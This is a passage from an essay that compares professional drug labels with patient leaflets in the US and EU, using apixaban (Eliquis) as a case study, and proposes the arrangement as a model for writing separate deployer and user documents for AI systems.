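# Prescriber labels and patient leaflets as a model for documenting AI systems

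## Why medicines come with two documents

A prescription medicine can come with two official documents, and in the European Union it nearly always does. One is a technical text for the professionals who prescribe and dispense the medicine, and the other is a plain-language leaflet for the person who takes it. The manufacturer writes both documents, which should agree with each other, and a regulator approves them. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US and the European Commission or a national agency in the EU.

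Documents about AI systems also have two kinds of reader. A hospital or employer that buys a system needs technical facts about it, while the people who work with it, or whose cases it helps to decide, need a short account they can follow. Can an AI system have one document for its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) and another for its users without the two becoming inconsistent? Medicine is a sensible place to look for an answer, because regulators have managed such pairs of documents for more than fifty years, for products whose known risks change long after they go on sale.

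### The people around an AI system

A supermarket chain might use software to rank job applications. The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The chain is the deployer, and the store manager who opens the ranked list is the end user. The applicants are affected persons because the system influences decisions about them, though they may never see it or know it exists.

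Before it signs, head office wants to know how often the ranking is wrong and for which applicants. The manager needs to know that a low rank does not prove a candidate is bad, and what to check before rejecting one. An applicant mostly wants to know that software contributed to the decision and whom to ask for a review. A deployer document would serve head office, and a user document in plain language would serve the manager and the applicant, though they may well need separate versions.

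Suppose that a year after the sale the provider discovers that the software marks down people with long gaps in their employment. It corrects the deployer document but not the user document, so the manager keeps trusting the low ranks of parents who are returning to work. This is divergence, which means that the two documents contradict each other or the shorter one lacks something it had to include. Other omissions don't count, because a short document always leaves things out and most omissions are harmless.

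A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained AI model and describes its intended uses and measured performance, including for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card is a longer report that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish when they release a major model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested its safety and what safeguards the company added.

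### The professional label

The professional label of a medicine is a long document, not the sticker on the bottle that most people call a label. In the US, it is called the Prescribing Information and can have up to seventeen numbered sections, from the approved uses and doses to the clinical trials that support them. Its EU name is the Summary of Product Characteristics, or SmPC.

The vocabulary differs across the Atlantic in another way. In the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, "labeling" covers the Prescribing Information, the text on cartons and containers, and any approved documents for patients. In the EU "labelling" means only the text on the packaging. The umbrella term there is "product information", which in the EMA's *Electronic product information (ePI)* takes in the SmPC, the leaflet and the packaging text together. (The EMA is the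 European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the whole Union.)

In a drug company, a team writes the professional label. *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a team with members from every stage of research. Marketing staff identify the commercial messages, and a liability lawyer may review the wording of a particular warning. The team has to annotate every statement in the draft with the study report or summary that supports it. This work is tedious, but it helps keep documents from diverging, because a writer who knows which study supports a sentence can tell when the sentence is out of date and look for the same claim elsewhere.

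The company then submits its draft to the FDA with the application to sell the drug. The FDA's reviewers include doctors who specialise in the disease, statisticians and experts on medication errors, and they typically go through several rounds of editing with the company. If they cannot agree on the text, the FDA does not approve the drug. This gives the FDA much more leverage over the text than it would have if it could only object afterwards. In the EU, the SmPC is also part of the approval process. The European Commission approves it, on the EMA's advice, for medicines that may be sold throughout the Union, and national agencies approve it for the rest.

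The prescriber label is meant for doctors, pharmacists and nurses, but many others study it closely. The company's safety staff check whether it already lists a reported side effect, and its marketers base their campaigns on it. Foreign regulators, competitors and liability lawyers read it too, and RAPS concedes that these other audiences may influence what the company includes and how it words it. The label is therefore already something of a compromise before anyone rewrites it in plain language.

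### The patient leaflet

In the EU, the patient leaflet is called the package leaflet and comes folded inside the box. According to EUPATI, a European programme that teaches patients how medicines are developed, the company must include in it everything from the summary of product characteristics (SmPC) that is "necessary and useful for the patient". The leaflet should answer questions such as whether the patient can take the medicine with food or while pregnant.

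The US has two main kinds of patient leaflet, and which one a drug has, if any, depends on the drug. The FDA requires a Medication Guide in three situations:

- information for patients could help to prevent serious side effects;
- the drug has a serious risk that might change a patient's mind about taking it;
- the drug matters to health and works only if patients follow the directions closely.

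The pharmacy must hand over the Medication Guide every time it dispenses the drug. The older Patient Package Insert is required only for oral contraceptives and medicines that contain estrogen. A company may write one for another drug and the FDA may approve it, but no rule requires anyone to give it to the patient, who may never see it. Some products, such as injector pens and skin patches, also have separate step-by-step Instructions for Use.

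### How patients came to have a document of their own

Drug regulators long treated the doctor as the person who needed information about a medicine. US courts took a similar view. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that has properly warned the prescriber has generally met its duty to warn the patient.

The preamble to the FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023), a proposed rule on patient documents, describes the history of patient leaflets in the United States. In June 1970, the agency published a regulation that required makers of oral contraceptives to give patients an insert about the product's benefits and risks. It added a similar requirement for estrogen products in 1977. In July 1979, the FDA proposed written information for most prescription drugs, but the final rule of September 1980 covered only a limited number of them, and the agency revoked it in September 1982.

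In Europe, Directive 92/27/EEC of 1992 made a patient leaflet compulsory for every medicine unless the packaging itself carried all the required information. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's general code on medicines, incorporated the rule in 2001.

The FDA tried again in 1995 with a two-part plan. Manufacturers would write Medication Guides for a small number of drugs that posed a serious public health concern. For all other drugs, the FDA would leave the job to the private sector, with targets of getting useful written information to 75 percent of people with new prescriptions by 2000 and 95 percent by 2006. Congress wrote the same targets into law in 1996 and barred the FDA from imposing a uniform content or format on the voluntary material as long as the private sector was meeting the targets.

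The part about Medication Guides became a final rule in December 1998. The FDA then expected that no more than 5 to 10 products a year would need one. The actual figure has been about 20 to 25 a year, at least twice what the agency expected, and by 2023 there were more than 550 Medication Guides. The FDA attributes the growth to the types of drugs it has approved since. A rule that requires the patient document only in serious cases depends on somebody's judgement of what is serious, and the FDA underestimated how often it would decide that a product needed one.

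### An approved leaflet or a pharmacy printout

EU law requires a paper leaflet with regulator-approved text in each medicine pack, according to *Overview of the pilots in Europe* (2026), a review of electronic leaflet trials. In the US, every prescription drug has Prescribing Information, but many have no approved document for patients.

American patients do, however, usually get a printout from the pharmacy, known in the trade as consumer medication information. Private publishers write these printouts and sell them to pharmacies. The FDA does not approve them, the drug's manufacturer is not involved, and printouts about the same drug can differ greatly between publishers.

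To find out whether the private sector was meeting its targets, the FDA commissioned a series of studies. Trained shoppers took new prescriptions to randomly chosen pharmacies, and experts graded whatever paper came back:

- In 1999 the shoppers filled 918 prescriptions at 306 pharmacies in eight states. With 87 percent of them they received a printout, but only 19 percent came with acceptable information on who should not take the drug and what to do in that case.
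- In 2001, across 384 pharmacies in 44 states, 89 percent of prescriptions came with a printout. Fewer than 10 percent of the leaflets met the criteria on contraindications, precautions and how to avoid harm.
- In 2008, across 365 pharmacies in 41 states, 94 percent of patients received a printout, and about 70 percent of the material met the minimum criteria for usefulness.

By 2008, pharmacies had largely succeeded in getting leaflets to patients, but the leaflets still fell well short of what Congress had asked for. These studies are old, and they graded leaflets against a checklist rather than tracking what happened to patients. But the leaflets scored worst on the facts patients most need to get right, and the FDA still relied on the findings in 2023 when it argued for a new rule.

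Anyone writing rules for AI systems would face the same choice. They could require a user document for every system, as the EU does for medicines, or only for systems judged risky. The American record suggests that if only risky systems require one, people will still get explanations of the others, but from whoever has an incentive to write them, and those writers may not have access to the provider's evidence.

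Both sides are now revising their arrangements. The EU published a new code on medicines, Directive (EU) 2026/2649, on 3 December 2026. It takes effect on 23 December, but most of the reform will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. The directive repeals the 2001 code, as stated in its full title, which appears in InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the European Commission's health department, lists among its legal priorities common standards for electronic versions of the leaflet, the SmPC and the packaging text, which the Commission intends to adopt by the second quarter of 2028.

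The American proposal would bring the US closer to the European position. It would create a single page called Patient Medication Information for every prescription drug used outside hospital. The manufacturer would write the page and the FDA would approve it. It would have four fixed headings: what the drug is, important safety information, common side effects and directions for use. Over five years it would replace both the Medication Guide and the Patient Package Insert. The FDA estimated the net cost over ten years at about $193 million and the benefit at about $1.6 billion, mostly because people would spend less time searching for information. The benefit estimate is uncertain, ranging from $127.5 million to $4.3 billion, and at the low end the benefit might not cover the cost.

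The FDA stopped taking comments on the proposal in November 2023. The *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of HHS, the FDA's parent department, classed the proposal as a long-term action and gave July 2026 as the date for a final rule. The FDA's undated page, *Patient Medication Information (PMI)*, mentions no final rule and describes the agency as reviewing the comments.

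## What each document says about the same drug

Apixaban, which Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis, is an anticoagulant, or blood thinner. Doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. They also prescribe it to treat clots in the legs and lungs, and to prevent them after a hip or knee replacement. It is a convenient test case because it has all four documents: the Prescribing Information and Medication Guide in the US, and the SmPC and package leaflet in the EU.

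The two US documents are in one file, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, and both are dated April 2025. The two EU documents are in the EMA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* for Eliquis. The versions compared below are from December 2025, though the leaflet has a blank where the company prints the month and year. The EMA's *Eliquis* page lists a later procedure that affected the product information on 1 April 2026.

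### The two professional labels

The US label opens with the Highlights, a summary that gives the number of the full section for most of its points. The first sentence warns prescribers that the summary is incomplete. The Eliquis Highlights also list six subsections that changed in April 2025, so a doctor who knows the old label can go straight to the new text. The Medication Guide has a revision date but no list of changes, so a patient who picks up a refill would have to compare two copies to see what changed.

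The FDA reserves the boxed warning, near the top of the Highlights, for the most serious risks. The Eliquis warning lists two. Patients who stop the drug too early can develop clots, and patients who have a spinal injection or puncture can bleed around the spinal cord, which can paralyse them.

The full text follows in up to seventeen numbered sections. The early sections cover the prescriber's everyday questions about uses, doses, contraindications (situations in which a patient must not take the drug), warnings, side effects and interactions. The evidence comes later, with animal studies in section 13 and clinical trials in section 14. Section 17 lists what the prescriber should tell the patient. Companies leave out sections that do not apply, and the Eliquis label has no section 9 (abuse and dependence) or section 15 (references).

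In the EU, the EMA sets the headings in its Quality Review of Documents (QRD) template. *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2024), version 10.4 of the template, divides the SmPC into ten sections. The first three identify the product. Section 4 covers clinical use in nine subsections, from approved uses (4.1) to overdose (4.9). Section 5 explains how the drug works and includes the trial results, section 6 covers ingredients, shelf life and storage, and the last four give the company, the authorisation number and the dates. The template has no summary page or boxed warning. To find the most serious risks of Eliquis, a doctor has to read 4.3 and 4.4, and 4.4 alone takes up about five pages.

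### The two patient documents

Every EU leaflet has the same six numbered parts, which the EMA template puts in this order:

1. The medicine and its uses
2. Points to check before taking it, such as contraindications and other medicines
3. Doses and directions
4. Side effects
5. Storage
6. Ingredients, pack sizes and the company's details

Most headings in the Eliquis Medication Guide are questions a patient might ask, such as "How should I take Eliquis?" The order is different too. The first question is about the most important information, and the second is about the drug's purpose.

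The table matches each part of the professional labels to the corresponding part of the patient documents. Numbers in the last column refer to the six parts of the leaflet listed above. The EU mapping comes largely from notes in the EMA template, which link each part of the leaflet to the SmPC section it should reflect.

| Subject | US label section | Place in the Eliquis Medication Guide | SmPC section | Place in the EU leaflet |
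|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest risks | Boxed warning | "Most important information", at the top | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Approved uses | 1 | "What is Eliquis?" | 4.1 | 1 |
| Dose and method | 2 | "How should I take Eliquis?", without doses in milligrams | 4.2 | 3 |
| Forms and appearance | 3 | Strengths only, under the ingredients | 3 | 6 |
| Contraindications | 4 | "Do not take Eliquis if" | 4.3 | 2 |
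| Warnings and precautions | 5 | Mostly at the top | 4.4 | 2, partly 3 and 4 |
| Side effects | 6 | At the top and under "possible side effects", without rates | 4.8 | 4 |
| Interactions | 7 | At the top and under "Before taking Eliquis" | 4.5 | 2 |
| Pregnancy, age, kidney and liver disease | 8 | Mostly under "Before taking Eliquis" | 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 | 2 and 3 |
| Driving and machines | No separate section | Absent | 4.7 | 2 |
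| Abuse and dependence | 9 (unused for Eliquis) | Absent | No separate section | No separate place |
| Overdose | 10 | "How should I take Eliquis?" | 4.9 | 3 |
| Name and composition | 11 | Title and ingredients | 1, 2, 6.1 | Title, 1, 2 and 6 |
| How the drug acts | 12 | A few words at the top | 5.1 | 1, in brief |
| How the body absorbs and clears it | 12 | Absent | 5.2 | Absent |
| Animal studies | 13 | Absent | 5.3 | Absent |
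| Clinical trials | 14 | Absent | 5.1 | Absent |
| References | 15 (unused for Eliquis) | Absent | No equivalent | Absent |
| Packs, storage and disposal | 16 | "How should I store Eliquis?", storage only | 6.3 to 6.6 | 5 and 6 |
| Products not to mix with it | No separate section | Absent | 6.2 | Absent |
| Advice to pass on to the patient | 17 | Throughout | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Company, authorisation number, dates | End of the text | End of the text | 7 to 10 | 6, without the number |

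Almost everything the patient documents leave out is evidence. The template lets a company describe a medicine's benefits in the first part of the leaflet, case by case, if the text is consistent with the SmPC and is not promotional. The Eliquis leaflet describes what a clot can do to the brain or lungs, but neither patient document gives any number for the drug's benefit. The US label includes figures from ARISTOTLE, a trial that compared apixaban with the older blood thinner warfarin in 18,201 people with atrial fibrillation. Each year, 1.27 percent of the apixaban group had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 1.60 percent of the warfarin group.

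### Stopping the drug early

The boxed warning on stopping is based partly on what happened when the ARISTOTLE trial ended. Patients in the warfarin group generally stayed on warfarin or a similar drug. Doctors generally switched the apixaban patients to that type of drug with two days of overlap, so some may have had too little protection until it took full effect. Over the next 30 days, the apixaban group had 21 strokes or clots elsewhere among 6,791 patients (0.3 percent), while the warfarin group had 5 among 6,569 (0.1 percent). The numbers are small, and these patients were changing drugs rather than simply stopping. But the warning covers oral anticoagulants in general, and it makes sense that clots become more likely when patients stop taking a drug that prevents them.

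The FDA-approved label gives US prescribers the warning in a box, the reason for it in section 5.1 and the numbers in section 14.1. Prescribers should consider another anticoagulant if a patient stops taking the drug for any reason other than abnormal bleeding or the end of the treatment course. Section 17 has a different instruction for them to pass on to patients, which is not to stop without talking to their doctor first.

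Only that second instruction appears in the Medication Guide, where it is the first topic under the first heading. The guide omits the figures 21 and 5 and gives a blunt reason: "Stopping ELIQUIS increases your risk of having a stroke." It repeats the instruction twice later and also advises patients to refill the prescription before they run out.

The EU documents describe the same danger but give it much less prominence. In the SmPC, it is a short passage in the middle of section 4.4 about patients who stop because of bleeding, surgery or another procedure. In the leaflet, it comes at the end of "How to take Eliquis", after the doses for every condition and the advice on missed tablets. The leaflet's wording is also softer and says that the risk of a clot "could be higher" if treatment ends too early. The patient's wallet card, included in the pack, has a stronger warning that mentions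 stroke. A patient who reads only the card may therefore understand the danger better than one who reads the leaflet.

### Bleeding

All four documents agree that apixaban can cause serious bleeding, but only the professional labels contain enough to judge how likely it is.

The US label reports bleeding separately for each trial, with figures for both apixaban and the comparison drug. In ARISTOTLE, 327 of 9,088 patients on apixaban had a major bleed, compared with 462 of 9,052 on warfarin. The rates were 2.13 and 3.09 per 100 patient-years (equivalent to 100 people taking the drug for a year). Ten patients on apixaban and 37 on warfarin died of bleeding. In AVERROES, which compared apixaban with aspirin, there were more major bleeds on apixaban (45 among 2,798 patients) than on aspirin (29 among 2,780), although the difference could be due to chance.

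Whether apixaban increases or reduces bleeding depends on what the patient would otherwise take. The Medication Guide says only that bleeding was the most common side effect in adults and that it can be fatal. A patient who is alarmed by this and asks to go back to warfarin would be choosing the drug that caused more major bleeding in the ARISTOTLE trial.

The guide explains what bleeding looks like better than the label does. Section 17 of the label has a general instruction to teach patients the signs of bleeding and of hypovolemia (too little blood in circulation). The guide lists specific signs: unusual bleeding from the gums, stools that look like tar, vomit that looks like coffee grounds, and dizziness or weakness. The writers had to add this detail because patients need signs they can recognize and act on, and the word "hypovolemia" doesn't give them any.

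EU documents express the frequency of side effects on a fixed scale. The SmPC has the exact bands, and the EMA template recommends a simpler wording for the leaflet:

| Term | Range in the SmPC | Wording in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | May affect more than 1 in 10 people |
| Common | At least 1 in 100 but below 1 in 10 | May affect up to 1 in 10 people |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000 but below 1 in 100 | May affect up to 1 in 100 people |
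| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000 but below 1 in 1,000 | May affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | Below 1 in 10,000 | May affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |
| Not known | No estimate possible from the data | Frequency cannot be estimated from the available data |

The leaflet drops the lower limit of each band because, according to the template, user testing found that people do not understand two-sided ranges well. (How patients read the words themselves is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

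The frequency scale is misleading for bleeding. Section 4.8 of the EMA's SmPC for Eliquis reports that 24.3 percent of patients in the warfarin trial had bleeding-related side effects. The leaflet gives no total. Under "common", meaning up to 1 in 10, it lists bleeding in the eyes, the stomach or bowel, the rectum, the urine, the nose and the gums, along with bruising. Each entry matches the SmPC's table, but a patient could easily conclude that about one person in ten bleeds. The two texts do not contradict each other and the template does not ask for a total, so this is not divergence in the sense used here.

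The leaflet also omits how long patients took apixaban in the trials behind these frequencies. The average was 20 days in the hip and knee trials and 1.7 years in the atrial fibrillation trials, yet anaemia is "common" in both lists.

### Taking an antifungal drug at the same time

Ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections, raises the amount of apixaban in the blood. It blocks both an enzyme that breaks apixaban down (CYP3A4) and a protein that pumps it out of cells (P-gp). The SmPC reports that people's total exposure to apixaban doubled when they took the two drugs together, which increases the risk of bleeding. Ritonavir, an HIV drug, also blocks both the enzyme and the protein.

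The US and EU labels for apixaban give doctors different advice about combining it with drugs that strongly inhibit both CYP3A4 and P-gp, such as ketoconazole. The US label tells them to halve the apixaban dose for adults who take 5 or 10 mg twice a day, and to avoid the combination for those already on 2.5 mg. The EU label says the combination is "not recommended" at any dose. Neither label is mistaken, since two regulators can read similar evidence and set different rules.

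The EU leaflet lists ketoconazole and ritonavir among the medicines that may increase the effect of Eliquis. The same list includes diltiazem, a heart drug for which the SmPC requires no change of dose. The SmPC separates combinations that doctors should avoid from those that need no dose adjustment, but the leaflet lists them together and leaves the decision to the doctor. The template suggests a way to keep the distinction, with separate groups for medicines the patient must not combine, those to avoid and those that need precautions. The Eliquis leaflet does this only for other blood thinners, which also appear under "Do not take".

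The Medication Guide does not mention ketoconazole or ritonavir. It warns that certain medicines may increase the risk of "bleeding or stroke" and refers the reader back to the first section for details. The list there includes aspirin, some antidepressants and other blood thinners, all of which increase bleeding, but none of the drugs that weaken apixaban and so make a stroke more likely. One of these is St John's wort, a herbal remedy sold without a prescription. US prescribers should avoid combining it with apixaban, and the EU leaflet lists it. An American patient has to rely on the guide's general instruction to tell the doctor about every medicine and supplement, and on the doctor or pharmacist spotting the problem.

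### Where the US and EU labels differ

The professional labels differ in some of their content as well as their layout. The US label has two contraindications for apixaban, active abnormal bleeding and severe allergy. The EU label has five, adding certain liver diseases, conditions with a high risk of major bleeding, and treatment with another anticoagulant except in a few special situations. The US label includes some of these extra risks as warnings, which give the doctor more discretion to prescribe the drug than contraindications do.

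The US and EU leaflets contradict each other on missed doses. American patients should take a missed tablet later the same day and never double up, while EU patients who miss the morning tablet may take it together with the evening one. Each leaflet agrees with the professional label for its own market, so the contradiction appears only when comparing documents across markets. Anyone who checks a patient document for consistency needs to know which professional document and which market it belongs to.

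The US and EU labels also present evidence differently. The US label keeps efficacy trials in their own section and gives side effects as counts and percentages, usually with the comparison group in the next column. It also warns that rates from one drug's trials are not directly comparable with rates from another's, and may not match rates in practice. The EU label puts trial results under pharmacology, in section 5.1. Section 4.8, on side effects, has a summary with some percentages, followed by one large table. The table has a column for each use of the drug, with a word such as "common" or "rare" in each cell, but no column for the comparison drug.

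The US tables are more useful to a doctor choosing between apixaban and warfarin, but the EU table is much easier to turn into a leaflet. The EU professional label already gives the rates in words, so the leaflet writer only has to copy each word across, and a reviewer can check the result line by line.

Even so, the Eliquis leaflet contains a small error. The list for patients with clots in the legs or lungs gives bleeding in the mouth as common, which matches the SmPC, and then again as uncommon, in an entry that also covers coughing up blood. That entry is correct in the list for atrial fibrillation, so someone may have copied it from there. The error is harmless, but it went uncorrected in the leaflet for a heavily regulated product, in the part that is easiest to check.

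### How a label becomes a leaflet

The writers adapted the professional labels for patients by leaving material out, replacing technical terms, reordering points by urgency, and turning findings into instructions and rates into words. Each change makes the text easier to use but loses something.

The leaflet leaves out the trial results, so patients cannot use it to weigh benefit against harm. Sometimes it also leaves out a warning. The template requires every contraindication to appear in the leaflet and cautions against dropping complex details. The SmPC's list of conditions that rule out apixaban because of the bleeding risk includes ulcers, some cancers, aneurysms, recent brain or spinal injury, and recent brain, spinal or eye surgery. The leaflet reduces this to a disease in an organ that increases the risk of serious bleeding, and gives a stomach or bowel ulcer and recent brain bleeding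 as examples. This is divergence on a strict reading of the template, and a person who had eye surgery last week might well not realise that the description applies to them.

Cutting details makes a document easier to maintain, though. The Medication Guide gives no doses in milligrams, because the prescriber sets the dose. If the recommended dose changed, that part of the guide would still be correct. The EU leaflet repeats the doses for each use, so when the doses in the SmPC change, the leaflet normally has to be edited too.

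Plain words can blur distinctions that technical terms make. The US label uses "thrombotic events" for clots that may form when a patient stops the drug, and "hematomas" for blood that collects around the spine when a patient on the drug has a spinal puncture. The first comes from too little anticoagulation, and the second is a form of bleeding. The Medication Guide uses "blood clots" for both. It adds "hematoma" in brackets, but a careful reader could still wonder how a medicine that prevents clots can cause one.

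The order of the leaflet depends on somebody's judgement of what is urgent. The Medication Guide covers stopping the drug, bleeding and spinal injections before it explains what Eliquis is. The EU template leaves writers less freedom, and it has changed slowly. *Update of the QRD template* (Buch, 2025), a presentation from the EMA's labelling office, counts ten versions in 29 years, with the last major revision in 2011. The EMA is now revising the template. Its *Product-information (QRD) templates* lists the changes, which include moving important information to the start of the leaflet and grouping it by subject. The EMA has also consulted on a separate section for key information. Buch's *Update on QRD template revision and 'Key information section' (KIS) survey* lists the objections, including that deciding what is "key" is subjective and that the section could oversimplify. The section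 would also repeat facts from the rest of the leaflet unless the writers moved them there, and each repeated fact would have to be updated in both places.

Instructions to patients can be stronger or weaker than the findings behind them. Both professional labels describe apixaban as "not recommended" for people with artificial heart valves, citing a lack of studies. The Medication Guide is firmer, stating that the drug is not for these people, while the EU leaflet is weaker, advising them to talk to their doctor before taking it. Neither patient document mentions the lack of studies.

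The provider of the supermarket's recruitment software would face the same choice about applicants with employment gaps. It might tell the manager to read those applications in full before rejecting anyone, and that instruction must be as firm as the evidence justifies.

Replacing a rate with a word removes the comparison group and the length of treatment, and it can hide changes in the rate. "Common" covers rates from 1 percent to just under 10 percent. If new data showed that a side effect affected 9 percent of patients rather than 2 percent, the company would have to correct any percentage in the professional label, but the word in the leaflet could stay the same.

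## How the rules keep the leaflet in line with the professional label

The EU and the US keep the leaflet consistent with the professional label in the same three ways. The company must base the leaflet on the label, it must use some wording that the regulator has fixed in advance, and a single authority reviews both texts. These rules work best when a medicine is new, because the company and the regulator work on both documents at once. Consistency is harder to maintain years later, when a new risk emerges and the company has to change both texts while old boxes are still on pharmacy shelves.

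### Basing the leaflet on the label

Article 59(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires companies to write the package leaflet "in accordance with the summary of the product characteristics". It then lists, in a fixed order, what the leaflet must contain, including contraindications, precautions, interactions, special warnings, the dose, side effects, any risk of withdrawal effects, and what to do after an overdose or a missed dose. The leaflet must also take account of groups such as children, pregnant women and older people.

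The list in Article 59 matters as much as the general rule. A leaflet that omitted half the contraindications would not contradict the SmPC, so a ban on contradictions alone would not catch it. Because the list includes contraindications, a reviewer can treat a missing one as a fault. The list helps less when the leaflet covers a contraindication vaguely. The Eliquis leaflet, for example, covers recent eye surgery only with a general phrase about organs at risk of bleeding, which the company could argue is enough.

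The new EU code keeps the rule. The wording is almost the same in the final compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February, but article numbers may differ in the version published in December.

In the United States, section 208.20 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 208.20) requires a Medication Guide to be scientifically accurate, to be based on the approved professional label and not to conflict with it, though the guide need not use the same words. The section also prescribes headings and content, but leaves more room for judgement than the European list. For example, the guide must include side effects that are serious or frequent. A reviewer who finds a contradiction in a Medication Guide can point to the rule, but one who wants to add St John's wort to the Eliquis guide has to argue that the interaction is important enough to include.

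Neither rule protects patients from a mistake in the professional label, because a company that follows either rule will copy the mistake into the leaflet. A separate duty to keep the label up to date has to ensure that it matches the evidence.

Section 17 of the US label, on patient counselling, is another link to the patient document. Under 21 CFR 201.57, it must refer to any patient document the FDA has approved, and the full text of that document must follow the section or accompany the label. This is why the Eliquis Prescribing Information and Medication Guide are in one file. A doctor who reads to the end reaches the patient's version, though the rule can't ensure that the doctor counsels the patient. A reviewer can compare the two versions without looking for a second file.

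### Standard sentences in pairs

The EMA template fixes the headings and supplies standard sentences, often with one version for the SmPC and a plainer one for the leaflet. EU law requires one of these pairs. The SmPC must include a request for health professionals to report suspected side effects to the national reporting system, and the leaflet must include a request for patients to tell a doctor or pharmacist or report the effects themselves.

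Paired sentences are easy to maintain. To change the message, the regulator can rewrite both versions at once and tell every company to use them. The sentences are also easy to check, since a reviewer or even a simple program only has to look for the exact words.

If a pair of standard sentences doesn't match, however, the mismatch spreads to every leaflet that uses the pair. Eliquis tablets contain lactose, so the SmPC carries the standard sentence that patients with certain rare inherited problems in digesting sugars should not take the medicine. The standard sentence in the leaflet advises people who cannot tolerate some sugars to contact their doctor first. This is softer, but a reviewer who checks both documents against the template will find nothing wrong. There is a decent reason for the difference, since many people have trouble with milk, few of them have the inherited conditions,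 and a flat ban in plain language could scare people off a drug they need. Still, the softer wording was a choice, and it now applies to a very large number of medicines.

US rules set the exact wording of fewer sentences. Every Medication Guide must include one of these sentences, which says that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for purposes the guide does not list.

Standard pairs can only cover facts that many medicines share. When doctors discover a new side effect of one drug, somebody has to write one description of it for the professional label and another for the leaflet.

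### One authority for both texts

A company applying for an EU authorisation must include in its application the draft leaflet, mock-ups of the packaging and the results of testing the leaflet on patients. Under Article 61 of the 2001 directive, the authority must refuse the authorisation if the leaflet does not agree with the SmPC. The new code repeats this rule and also lets national authorities suspend a medicine's authorisation if the company ignores a notice to correct its leaflet or packaging. These penalties are too heavy for a misplaced word, so in ordinary cases the authority will presumably just send the draft back.

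The authority has less control over later changes that affect only the leaflet. A company must submit any proposed change that is unconnected with the SmPC, but it may go ahead if the authority has not objected within 90 days. This is sensible for a new layout or a clearer diagram, but riskier for rewording, because a change of style can also change the meaning. A writer may replace "hematoma" with "blood clot" thinking it only simplifies the text, and the new wording can take effect without anyone at the authority approving it.

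In both systems, reviewers read long documents under time pressure. They are likely to notice a missing contraindication or a contradictory dose, but less likely to notice that the Eliquis leaflet lists bleeding in the mouth twice, with different frequencies. EU reviewers also have to deal with translations. A medicine approved for the whole Union has a leaflet in every official language, and each translation is another chance for a sentence's meaning to change. Under both the old and the new code, the regulator's approval does not change the company's legal liability, so the company has its own reason to check.

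### A new safety finding in the EU

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that hospitals start to report inflammation of the pancreas in people who take apixaban. In the EU, the finding would normally reach the two documents in five steps:

1. The reports go into EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, where staff at the EMA and the national agencies look for patterns.
2. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA's safety committee, examines the pattern and usually asks the company for its own data.
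3. If the committee finds a link at least reasonably possible, it recommends new text for both the SmPC and the leaflet.
4. The EMA publishes that text with translations, and the company applies for a variation, which is a formal change to the medicine's authorisation. The committee often gives companies two months to apply.
5. Once the variation has gone through, the new SmPC and leaflet appear online and the company starts printing the new leaflet.

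The third step does the most to keep the leaflet consistent with the professional label. For example, the committee might add "pancreatitis" to the table in section 4.8 of the SmPC and describe it in the leaflet as severe pain in the upper belly that spreads to the back, with advice to get medical help. The same people agree on both wordings on the same day, using the same evidence. If several companies sell apixaban, they all receive the same two texts, so their leaflets should also stay consistent with one another.

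The variation takes longer when the regulator has more left to decide. If the company only inserts wording that the committee has already agreed, the change can go through quickly as a minor variation. If the company has to submit new data, the change is a major variation, which has a standard assessment period of 60 days. The regulator can shorten that period for an urgent safety problem. The text from the Council of the EU keeps this graduated system, which ranges from changes that need a full scientific assessment beforehand to changes that the company makes first and then reports to the regulator.

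Under an emergency procedure, a company can introduce an urgent safety restriction, such as a new contraindication, if it informs the authorities and they raise no objection within 24 hours. It must then apply for the matching variation within 15 days.

Even if the committee has not found a problem, companies must pass on, without undue delay, any new information that could affect the product information, including unfavourable trial results and any ban or restriction in another country. They must also keep the SmPC, the packaging text and the leaflet up to date with current scientific knowledge. The new code names all three in the same sentence, so a company that updated only the SmPC would be in breach. However, a regulator can enforce this only if it finds out about the breach, and if a company is slow to recognise a risk, the SmPC and the leaflet will be consistent with each other but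 both out of date.

### The same finding in the US

If the company discovers the pancreas problem first, it can change the US professional label before the FDA has approved the new text. It sends the FDA a "changes being effected" supplement and may start using the revised label as soon as the agency receives the supplement. A company can use this procedure if it has new information and wants to add or strengthen a warning, a contraindication, the description of a side effect or an instruction for safer use, but not to weaken a warning. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and can reject it.

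The fast route does not normally extend to the Medication Guide. Under 21 CFR 314.70, changes to the guide need the FDA's approval in advance, except for details such as the manufacturer's address and the revision date. Most changes to the Highlights at the front of the professional label need advance approval too. A company could therefore use the fast route to add pancreatitis to section 5 of the full label, while patients continued to receive a Medication Guide without it until the FDA had reviewed the new version, which can take months. If someone thinks of it, the FDA can avoid this gap by asking the company to use the fast route for the guide as well.

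The FDA wants to check the wording of a leaflet warning first because a patient who reads an alarming and badly worded one may stop taking the drug, which for apixaban could mean a stroke. A doctor is better placed to judge a provisional warning. Still, the American rules allow the leaflet to differ temporarily from the professional label, and this is most likely just after someone has discovered a new danger. If the provider of the supermarket's recruitment software worked under such a rule, head office would learn at once that the software marked down people with employment gaps, but the store manager would learn it only after a review.

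The FDA can also act first. Section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, allows the agency to order a safety change to a label, with a deadline for each stage:

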